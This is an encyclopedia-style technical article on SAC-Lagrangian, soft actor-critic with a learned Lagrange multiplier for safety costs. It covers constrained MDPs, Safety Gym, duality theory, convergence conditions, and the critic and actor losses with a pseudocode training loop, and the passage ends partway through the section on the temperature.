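# SAC-Lagrangian: soft actor-critic with a learned penalty for safety costs

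## Background: constrained reinforcement learning and soft actor-critic

SAC-Lagrangian is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some separately measured harm below a limit. It combines soft actor-critic (SAC), a general method from 2018 for training agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as motor commands, with the Lagrangian method from constrained optimisation. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for the harm from the objective, raising the penalty's weight while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. Researchers usually test it on simulated robots, although one of the earliest uses was on a real four-legged robot.

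### Policies, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. For example, a small wheeled robot might have to drive to a goal across a floor marked with hazard zones. At each time step, it receives a state (its speed and heading, the direction of the goal, and the distance to nearby hazards) and chooses an action (how hard to turn and how hard to drive). The policy, written π, maps states to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is represented by a neural network. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions, and the robot samples its action from that distribution. After each action, the environment returns a reward, such as the distance gained towards the goal in that step. An episode is one run from a starting position to the next reset.

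The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms instead use the discounted return, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

A critic is a second network that predicts the discounted return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. This prediction is written Q(s, a). The prediction for one step should equal the reward just received plus γ times the prediction for the next step. Training shrinks the gap between the two, and it can start before an episode ends. In actor-critic methods, the policy network is called the actor, and it learns by shifting probability towards the actions that the critic scores highly.

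### The constrained problem

So far the robot has no reason to avoid the hazard zones. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed keeping safety separate from task performance and making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued against the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step inside a hazard zone, because a designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The robot learns to drive through the hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for what happens during training, when much of the damage could occur.

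The formal object is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of an ordinary decision problem, plus one or more cost functions, each with a limit that a human picks. With a single cost the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

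Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t the cost at step t, T the last step of the episode and d the cost limit. For the robot, c_t is 1 if it is in a hazard zone at step t and 0 otherwise, so a limit of d = 25 allows an average of 25 steps per episode in hazard zones. Some authors discount the costs as well as the rewards. The limit d then applies to the discounted cost and has a different value.

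In this problem, more reward is always better, but once the expected cost is below d, lowering it further has no benefit. Ray and colleagues justify this by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a system does not become meaningfully safer. This formulation also means that whenever hazards lie between the robot and its reward, the best policy will tend to incur as much cost as the limit allows.

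The symbol 𝔼 denotes an expectation, so the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, and a single episode may exceed it. The average is taken over the policy's random choices, randomness in the environment and the starting layouts. Suppose half of the layouts are open and half are crowded. A policy that incurs a cost of 5 in the open ones and 45 in the crowded ones averages 25 and is feasible. So is a policy that never touches a hazard in 39 episodes and then stays in one for all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a unit of cost represents, which could be a scuffed wheel or a struck pedestrian. The CMDP framework also allows stricter constraints, on the mean of the worst outcomes or on each state separately, but the standard SAC-Lagrangian constrains the average.

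The definition also concerns a finished policy, and does not limit the cost the agent incurs during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report the cost rate, which is the total training cost divided by the number of environment steps.

### Safety Gym

The robot among hazard zones closely resembles a task in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments released with the 2019 paper and used in much of the later testing. Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it has to coordinate the driven wheels even to go straight. Doggo is a quadruped with three controls in each leg, and it has to learn to walk first.

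There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button, it must press the highlighted button among several. In Push, it must push a box into the goal area. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained versions, one with some unsafe elements and one with many, which makes 18 environments. Another nine have no unsafe elements and are used for debugging. The unsafe elements are hazard zones (circles on the floor that the robot can pass through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Different environments assign costs to different elements. The easier Goal version, for example, contains one vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost.

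The simulator reshuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. By default, the cost at a step is 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 if not, however many unsafe things happen at once. In the 2019 experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit d is 25, so a policy that exactly meets the limit does something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. The experimenters chose that limit themselves, because the environments define the costs but leave d to the user.

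### Soft actor-critic

Even a 2.5% rate of unsafe steps adds up over a long training run. Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and their Doggo robots for 100 million. If every run had averaged exactly the limit over all of training, each Point or Car robot would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps, and each Doggo 2.5 million. These steps are harmless in a simulator. On hardware, the number of training steps affects safety, because at a given cost rate an algorithm that learns from a tenth of the experience causes a tenth of the harm.

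How much experience an algorithm needs depends heavily on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy only with data collected by the current policy or a very recent version of it. The two standard examples, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a fresh batch of 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes, for each round of the 2019 experiments with Point and Car. An off-policy algorithm keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state; safe variants add the cost. Old transitions remain usable after the policy changes because they still correctly record what happened when the robot took a given action, such as turning left at the edge of a hazard. The critic's update uses the current policy only to choose the action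 that would come next.

Ray and colleagues raise the same point in their conclusions, though they tested no such method. They write that standard model-free algorithms without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." With a buffer, an agent can learn from one drive into a hazard zone over many updates.

SAC is an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the version on which SAC-Lagrangian builds. Its actor is stochastic: for each state the network gives the mean and the spread of a distribution over actions, and the robot samples from it. What sets SAC apart from most of its relatives is that it pays the actor for this randomness. The objective adds an entropy bonus at every step,

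$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big],$$

where the entropy ℋ measures how spread out the policy's choices are in state s_t, and the temperature α sets how much that is worth relative to reward. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns. The bonus keeps the robot exploring. If two routes round a hazard are equally short, the policy goes on using both instead of settling early on one, and it still drops routes that are clearly bad.

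The 2018 version also adjusts α automatically. The designer sets a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy's entropy is below that minimum and lowers it when the entropy is above it. α therefore acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the entropy constraint, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a second multiplier for a constraint on cost.

SAC trains two reward critics separately and uses the lower of their two predictions. Any critic scores some actions too high and others too low, and because the actor moves towards the actions with the highest scores, it tends to select overestimated ones. Using the lower prediction counteracts this bias. Haarnoja and colleagues could solve even a 21-dimensional simulated humanoid task with a single critic, but using two made training markedly faster, especially on harder tasks.

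SAC's results on real robots are the most relevant evidence for using it in safety work. A small quadruped called Minitaur learned to walk in about 160,000 steps, or roughly 400 episodes and two hours of real time. Learning quickly matters here because too many falls will eventually damage the robot. On a second task, a three-fingered robotic hand had to turn a valve and was given the valve's position directly. SAC needed 3 hours, while earlier work with PPO had needed 7.4. The ratio deserves little weight because it comes from a single task, compares results across two papers, and was reported by SAC's inventors. The direction of the result agrees with their simulated benchmarks, where SAC performed about as well as the alternatives on easy tasks and clearly better on hard ones.

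According to the tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), standard SAC works well when the state is a short list of numbers but overfits easily when it learns from camera images, unless users add techniques such as data augmentation. Safety Gym's usual observations, simulated lidar and motion sensors, are short lists of numbers. The entropy bonus is less suited to safety, because a robot that acts at random near the edge of a hazard zone will sometimes step into it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises setting the minimum entropy low in safety-critical tasks, or leaving it out.

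Plain SAC also does not handle costs separately from reward. To keep the Minitaur upright, Haarnoja and colleagues had to add reward penalties for large pitch angles and for stretching the front legs under the body. A CMDP is meant to replace this kind of hand-made compromise.

### Where the name comes from

The 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues benchmarks PPO and TRPO, each in a plain form and in a Lagrangian form with a learned penalty. It also tests Constrained Policy Optimization, a relative of TRPO that computes its penalty from scratch at every update. The paper does not test SAC or SAC-Lagrangian, though later papers sometimes cite it for "the Lagrangian baselines" as a group, which could easily suggest that SAC-Lagrangian was included.

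The code that accompanied the paper does include a SAC version. OpenAI announced that code, called Safety Starter Agents, in its release post *Safety Gym* on 21 November 2019. The software index SourcePulse, in its entry *safety-starter-agents*, lists "experimental implementations of SAC and SAC-Lagrangian" next to the algorithms from the paper. OpenAI has since archived the repository.

Ha, Xu and colleagues posted *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* in February 2020, about three months after OpenAI's release, and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that year. Three of the five had also worked on the 2018 SAC paper, and they again used a Minitaur robot. They replaced a hand-set penalty for pitch with a constraint on how far the torso may tilt, and gave SAC a critic for that constraint and a learned multiplier. The constraint applies at each time step,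 not to the total over an episode. In describing the method, they refer to SAC with a safety constraint and do not use the name SAC-Lagrangian.

Yang and colleagues brought the name and the method together a year later, in a paper mainly about their own algorithm for limiting the worst outcomes. They credit SAC-Lagrangian to Ha and colleagues, remark that it "can be easily generalized" from limits on each step to a limit on a whole episode, and write out the episode version. It has one critic for reward and entropy, a safety critic for future cost, and an adaptive weight between them. A footnote adds that OpenAI's code takes a similar approach. It is hard to say who came first, because OpenAI's repository predates the walking paper, but its release date alone does not show when the SAC files were added.

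The Lagrangian method is not specific to SAC. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists six algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier, including versions of TRPO, PPO and SAC.

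## How a Lagrange multiplier turns a safety limit into a penalty

### The trouble with a fixed penalty

SAC maximises a single quantity, so using it on a CMDP requires combining reward and cost. The simplest way is to train the agent on r_t − λc_t, with a weight λ that the designer picks in advance. Ray and colleagues objected to this fixed penalty because the right weight is unknown before training and a fixed weight does not account for safety during training.

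Experiments support the first objection. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%. With λ fixed at 0.1, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah used only 13.9% but had a return of about zero, while a swimming robot exceeded the limit at 32.8%. Fixing λ at 100 cut the swimmer's torque to 2.4%, but a humanoid still used 30.5%. When the algorithm learned λ instead, the swimmer used 24% and the humanoid 24.3%. HalfCheetah ended slightly over the limit, at 26.7%, with a return of 1,547. These runs used PPO, but the difficulty of choosing λ does not depend on the learning algorithm.

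λ is hard to choose partly because it is measured in reward per unit of cost, so a designer who doubles all the rewards has to double λ as well to get the same behaviour. Tasks also differ in how much reward the agent gives up by avoiding hazards. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite in the style of Safety Gym. Return and cost were highly sensitive to the weight, and the best weight varied a lot between tasks. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) write that tuning such weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

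### From the limit to the penalty

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but uses the cost limit to set its weight. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. Now take one policy and choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, a larger λ always lowers L further, so there is no minimum and L goes to minus infinity. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and any positive λ would raise L, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where L is just the return. The problem

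$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, L(\pi,\lambda)$$

is therefore the original constrained problem: a policy that breaks the limit scores minus infinity, and any other policy scores its return.

This form is of little use for training, because the score drops to minus infinity as soon as the cost exceeds d. The method swaps the order:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\, L(\pi,\lambda) .$$

When λ is fixed, L is the expected return for the reward r_t − λc_t, plus a constant λd that doesn't depend on the policy. The inner problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning, so SAC or almost any other reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to it.

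The inner maximum depends only on λ and is called the dual function, g(λ). It is never lower than the best return that respects the limit, because L is at least J_r for every policy within the limit. The outer problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and g is convex because it is the maximum of these lines at each λ. The outer problem is therefore convex, with one variable per constraint, however many parameters the policy network has.

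The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a downhill step of size η is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big) .$$

λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The maximum with zero is there because a negative λ would pay the agent for entering hazard zones. If the policy with the highest return already meets the limit with room to spare, λ falls to zero and the agent simply maximises reward. At the solution,

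$$\lambda^{*}\,\big(J_c(\pi^{*}) - d\big) = 0 ,$$

a condition known as complementary slackness. Either the cost is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero.

### An example with two policies

Suppose the wheeled robot has only two policies available. Policy A drives straight through the hazard zones, with a return of 10 and a cost of 40. Policy B goes around most of them, with a return of 4 and a cost of 5. The limit d is 25. Then

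$$L(A,\lambda) = 10 - 15\lambda, \qquad L(B,\lambda) = 4 + 20\lambda, \qquad g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 15\lambda,\; 4 + 20\lambda) .$$

The first line falls and the second rises, so g is lowest where they cross, at λ* = 6/35, or about 0.171. Its value there is 7.43.

If the robot must always use the same policy, only B is allowed and the best return is 4, well below 7.43. But the limit applies to the average cost, so the robot can choose between A and B at random at the start of each episode. If it picks A with probability p, the expected cost is 5 + 35p and the expected return is 4 + 6p. The largest p the limit allows is 4/7, which gives a cost of exactly 25 and a return of 7.43. With mixtures allowed, the best feasible return equals the minimum of the dual function.

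λ* is also the price of the constraint. If the designer raises d from 25 to 26, p can rise by 1/35, which adds 6/35 to the return. Spoor and colleagues estimate this price from data as the slope of the curve of best achievable return against cost. Where the curve is steep, the limit is expensive. In the example the slope is the same for every limit between 5 and 40. From 40 upwards policy A is allowed, extra room is worth nothing and λ* = 0. Below 5 no policy is allowed, and λ grows without bound.

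The example shows Ray and colleagues' first objection in an extreme form. Any fixed weight below 6/35 produces policy A, with a cost of 40, and any weight above 6/35 produces policy B, with a cost of 5, so no weight reliably produces a cost of 25. The optimal weight is also the same for a limit of 10 as for a limit of 30, so the designer can't infer from it which limit the robot will meet.

A learned multiplier resolves Ray and colleagues' second objection only in part, though they write that formulating safety as a constraint resolves both. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.001, and the robot always follows whichever policy is better for the current λ. Each update then adds 0.015 to λ, and the robot runs policy A, at a cost of 40, for twelve updates before λ passes 0.171. A higher starting value or a larger η would shorten this phase, but setting either too high can reduce the agent's reward,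 according to OmniSafe's documentation, so some of the tuning remains.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

At λ = 6/35, policies A and B and every mixture of them score 7.43, so the penalised reward gives no reason to prefer the 4/7 mixture. Even with λ* known exactly, maximising that reward could produce A, which exceeds the limit, or B, which leaves most of the allowed cost unused.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is common. In their example, an agent moves among three places and has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible at the third. The optimal multipliers make a visit to any of the three worth the same, so every policy is optimal for the penalised reward, including one that stays in one place forever. Their general explanation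 is that a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often have optimal policies that are random. The best constrained policy also has to maximise the penalised reward at λ*, so when it is random, it ties with a deterministic one.

Continually updating λ solves this for behaviour averaged over the run. In the example, each update under A raises λ by 15η and each update under B lowers it by 20η, so λ stays near 6/35 only if the robot follows A in about 4/7 of the updates. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if each policy maximises the Lagrangian for the current λ, then behaviour averaged over the whole run meets the limits, and its reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to η.

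This guarantee covers the run as a whole, but a policy saved at any one update may still be A or B alone. One remedy is to save every policy from the run and draw one at random for each episode, which requires storing every version of the network. Averaging the networks' weights would not have the same effect. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prefer to give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training, while the robot is in use. Standard SAC-Lagrangian does neither, and its users usually deploy a single trained network.

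### Zero duality gap

The difference between the minimum of the dual function and the best feasible return is the duality gap. In the example it was 3.43 without mixtures and zero with them. In general, the gap can be positive when an optimisation problem is not convex, and return and cost are not convex or concave functions of a policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has zero gap anyway, under these assumptions:

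- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).
- The maximisation runs over all stochastic policies.
- Rewards and costs are discounted sums over an infinite horizon. Safety Gym's undiscounted episodes of 1,000 steps do not fit this literally.

Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a third policy with those shares. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and standard convex analysis then gives a gap of zero. In the example, a single policy that randomises its actions during the episode can have the same expected return and cost as tossing a coin at the start.

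The result requires one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for the robust problem, in which a policy must meet its limit under the worst case in a range of possible dynamics. The duality gap in that example is positive and closes when the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for a robot that trains in a simulator but must stay within its limit on real hardware, where friction and motor response are known only roughly.

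### What neural networks lose

A network can't represent every stochastic policy, and without that the gap is no longer exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. Suppose that for every possible policy the network has some setting of its parameters that comes within ε of it, where ε limits the total difference in action probabilities at any state. Write P* for the best feasible return over all policies, and D_θ for the minimum of the dual function when only the network's policies are available. With one constraint, their bound is

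$$P^{*} - \big(R_{\max} + \lambda_{\varepsilon} C_{\max}\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; D_{\theta} \;\le\; P^{*} .$$

R_max and C_max are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most R_max + λ_ε C_max, which is the largest reward plus the largest penalty in one step. With ε = 0.1, it is at most 10(R_max + λ_ε C_max).

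A grid experiment illustrates this. An agent has to cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Solving the inner maximisation exactly made the gap effectively vanish. With a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and settled only near zero. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and the coarsest policies failed to learn the task.

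Small values of ε are hard to justify for SAC. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in this literature output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution, so they can't approximate arbitrary distributions. SAC's actor is one of these networks. If the robot faces a hazard zone and the best policy is to swerve left or right with equal probability, the action distribution needs two peaks. A single bell curve centred between them puts most of its probability on driving straight into the hazard. The robot can still use both routes if small random differences in its earlier steering decide which side it passes, but the network then has less direct control over how often the robot takes each route.

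### Learning the policy fast and the multiplier slowly

A zero gap means that a suitable multiplier exists, but training still has to find it. Fully solving the inner problem for each λ would require a full training run per multiplier update. The alternative is to update the policy and the multiplier together, at different speeds. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, gave the first analysis of such a method for CMDPs.

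The multiplier λ changes slowly compared with the policy, so the policy can get close to the optimum for the current λ before λ changes much. Each multiplier update therefore uses the cost of a nearly optimal policy, which makes the update a downhill step on the dual function g. This follows from the envelope theorem, a result from economics that the slope of a maximum with respect to a parameter equals the slope with the maximiser held fixed. In the two-policy example, the slope of g is −15 where A is better and +20 where B is better, which equals −(J_c − d) in both cases. The update needs only the current policy's cost, and no estimate of how the policy would respond to a change in λ.

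Tessler and colleagues state the conditions on the step sizes for their own version. At update k, let η_θ(k) be the step size for the policy and η_λ(k) the one for the multiplier. Then

$$\sum_k \eta_\theta(k) = \sum_k \eta_\lambda(k) = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(\eta_\theta(k)^2 + \eta_\lambda(k)^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_\lambda(k)}{\eta_\theta(k)} \to 0 .$$

Because the sums of the step sizes are infinite, the steps never become too small to reach a distant solution. The finite sum of squares lets the sampling noise average out. The last condition makes the multiplier change more slowly than the policy. For example, η_θ(k) = k^(−0.6) and η_λ(k) = 1/k satisfy all three conditions, and after 100,000 updates the multiplier's steps are a hundredth of the size of the policy's. A critic must learn faster than both, because the policy is trained on its predictions and they have to be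 reliable.

How much this guarantees depends on the setting. According to Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Borkar's proof covers long-run average costs and policies stored as lookup tables, and it shows convergence only in the limit of infinite training. Panda and Bhatnagar allow a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features, and they prove that on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the Lagrangian's squared gradient below ε. The result is a nearly stationary point, which may not be the best policy. Tessler and colleagues also prove convergence only to a local solution, and they can show that it meets the limit only if every local minimum of the cost does.

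*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) proves convergence to the global optimum for parametrised policies, using the fact that the problem has zero duality gap when optimised over all policies. The shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps. Halving either one therefore takes about 32 times as many steps.

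Deep SAC departs from these proofs in several ways:

- Its step sizes are usually constant, so the ratio between the multiplier's speed and the policy's never goes to zero. If λ moves too fast for the policy to keep up, the two can oscillate.
- The policy gets only a few gradient steps between multiplier updates, whereas Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that it comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every λ.
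- Its critics are deep networks, which can be wrong in ways that a lookup table or a linear critic with well-chosen features can't.
- It trains on a replay buffer full of transitions from older policies, while Panda and Bhatnagar assume samples from the current one. They also assume finitely many states and actions, and SAC's usual tasks have continuous ones.

SAC-Lagrangian may still work in practice, but no theorem here establishes in advance whether a trained agent will meet its limit, so the user has to measure this.

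### What the entropy bonus changes

SAC also maximises a slightly different objective, because it pays for randomness. In the two-policy example this is helpful. Suppose the choice between A and B earns an entropy bonus with temperature α. The best probability of choosing A is then

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{(10-15\lambda)/\alpha}}{e^{(10-15\lambda)/\alpha} + e^{(4+20\lambda)/\alpha}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{6-35\lambda}{\alpha}\right),$$

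where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Without the bonus, the probability of A jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 6/35. With it, the probability falls smoothly and takes every value in between, so some λ gives exactly 4/7. For α = 1 that λ is 0.163, a little below 6/35. The maximiser is now unique for each λ, which removes the tie that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues identified. A single saved policy can therefore have a cost of exactly 25.

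How much this helps depends on the temperature. With α = 1, raising λ from 0.16 to 0.18 lowers the expected cost from 26.0 to 19.9. With α = 0.1, the same change lowers it from 39.4 to 6.7, so a small error in λ again determines whether the policy is close to A or close to B. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the entropy low for safety-critical tasks, which usually means a low temperature and therefore makes the policy's cost more sensitive to λ. The example also simplifies SAC, which rewards randomness in each action rather than in a choice between whole routes.

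## The losses and the training loop, step by step

SAC-Lagrangian takes one gradient step on each of its parts in turn (two reward critics, a safety critic, the actor, the temperature and the multiplier), then draws new data and repeats. The loop below is from Yang and colleagues' WCSAC, an algorithm for limiting the worst outcomes, but with an ordinary safety critic in place of their more elaborate one.

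```
initialise actor π, reward critics Q_r1 and Q_r2, safety critic Q_c
copy the three critics into target networks T_r1, T_r2, T_c
initialise α > 0, λ ≥ 0 and an empty replay buffer

repeat
    for each environment step
        sample a from π(·|s), carry it out, observe r, c and s'
        store (s, a, r, c, s') in the buffer

    for each gradient step
        draw a batch of (s, a, r, c, s') from the buffer
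        sample a new action a' from π(·|s') for each s'
        y_r = r + γ [ min(T_r1(s',a'), T_r2(s',a')) − α log π(a'|s') ]
        y_c = c + γ T_c(s',a')
        move Q_r1 and Q_r2 towards y_r
        move Q_c towards y_c

        sample a new action b from π(·|s) for each s
        change π to lower the mean of
            α log π(b|s) − min(Q_r1(s,b), Q_r2(s,b)) + λ Q_c(s,b)
        raise α if the entropy of π is below its minimum, else lower it
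        λ = max(0, λ + η [ mean Q_c(s,b) − d' ])
        move each target network a small step towards its critic
```

The multiplier's step size is η, and d' is the cost limit converted to the scale of discounted cost, which the safety critic predicts.

### Acting and storing

The robot samples an action from its policy, carries it out and stores the transition in the buffer, with reward and cost as separate numbers. If the buffer held the penalised reward r − λc, every stored transition would be out of date as soon as λ changed. Storing them separately keeps a drive into a hazard zone from the first minutes of training, when λ was near zero, just as usable once λ has reached 5.

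### Updating the critics

Each critic has a target, which combines what the robot just observed with a prediction for the next state. For the reward critics it is

$$y_r = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_{r,i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

and for the safety critic it is

$$y_c = c + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_c(s',a') .$$

A bar marks a target network. Both losses are squared errors over a batch from the replay buffer 𝒟:

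$$J_r = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_{r,i}(s,a) - y_r\big)^2\Big], \qquad J_c = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_c(s,a) - y_c\big)^2\Big] .$$

The action a comes from the buffer, because the stored reward and cost belong to it, while a' comes from the current policy.

Suppose the robot clips the edge of a hazard zone while driving towards the goal and receives a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 1. For the next state, the lower of the two reward predictions is 8 and the safety critic's target network predicts 3. With α = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and log π(a'|s') = −1, the targets are y_r = 0.02 + 0.99 × (8 + 0.2) = 8.14 and y_c = 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97.

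The 0.2 in the first target is the entropy bonus. The quantity −log π(a'|s') is large when the policy was unlikely to choose a', and its average over the policy's actions is the entropy. The reward critics therefore predict future reward plus future entropy bonuses, as *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) states explicitly for SAC-Lagrangian. OpenAI's tutorial page *Soft Actor-Critic* defines Q to include the bonuses from every step except the first, and the actor loss adds the bonus for that first step.

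The safety critic has no entropy term because its prediction has to be comparable with a cost limit, and an entropy bonus would shift that prediction by an amount that depends on α. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) prints the losses for the reward and safety critics side by side, and they differ only in the entropy term and the swap of cost for reward.

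Published formulas do not always agree on whether the critic's target includes entropy. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic for reward and entropy but prints a target without the entropy. An agent trained on the printed version would get a bonus for acting randomly now, but none for reaching states where it can act randomly later. The slip matters little for the paper's own method, which replaces the entropy bonus with a term that pulls the policy towards intermediate goals.

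Implementations also differ in the number of cost critics. The SAC-Lagrangian code of OmniSafe (2023) takes the lower prediction of two reward critics but uses only one cost critic. FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, uses two critics for the reward and two for each cost. Taking the lower of two cost predictions would be a mistake. The actor is trained to favor actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost is underestimated, and using the lower prediction makes that error worse.

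Target networks are there because a critic's target depends on a critic's own predictions. If the same network supplied both, each update would also move the value it was aiming at, and errors could feed on themselves. After every gradient step the algorithm therefore sets

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\,\bar{\theta},$$

where θ are the critic's parameters and θ̄ those of its copy. With FSRL's default of τ = 0.05, the copy closes half of a gap in about 14 steps.

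### Updating the actor

The actor minimises

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where Q_r is the lower of the two reward predictions. States come from the buffer and actions from the current policy. Plain SAC has the same loss without the last term.

For one state and fixed critics, the distribution that minimises this loss is

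$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The numerator is the action's penalised score, and α determines how strongly a difference in score affects the probabilities.

Suppose the robot has two actions in some state. Action 1 cuts across a hazard zone, with Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 6. Action 2 goes around, with Q_r = 8 and Q_c = 1. Their scores are 10 − 6λ and 8 − λ, which are equal at λ = 0.4. The robot is more likely to cut across when λ is below 0.4 and to go around when λ is above it. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 7 and 7.5. With α = 0.2, the odds in favour of action 2 are e^(0.5/0.2) = e^2.5, or about 12 to 1.

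A single gradient step moves the network only slightly towards these odds. For continuous actions, the actor also can't list the options and compare their scores. Haarnoja and colleagues instead write the action as a function of the state and a random number drawn from a fixed distribution. In the simplest case, the action is the network's mean plus its spread times the random number. The algorithm can then differentiate the loss through the action. If the critics predict that steering slightly more to the left would raise Q_r − λQ_c, the update shifts the mean to the left. The actor's update uses only the slope of the safety critic's prediction, so near a hazard the critic has to be right about how the cost changes with the steering angle, as well as about the average cost.

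### The temperature is a multiplier too

The temperature could be a constant, and OpenAI's tutorial uses that version for simplicity. But α is hard to choose by hand for much the same reason as λ: it is measured in reward per unit of entropy, so its best value depends on the size of the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues add that the size of the returns also changes during training, as the policy improves. The minimum entropy that replaces a hand-set temperature is formally a constraint:

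$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big] \ge \bar{\mathcal{H}} \;\text{ for all } t .$$

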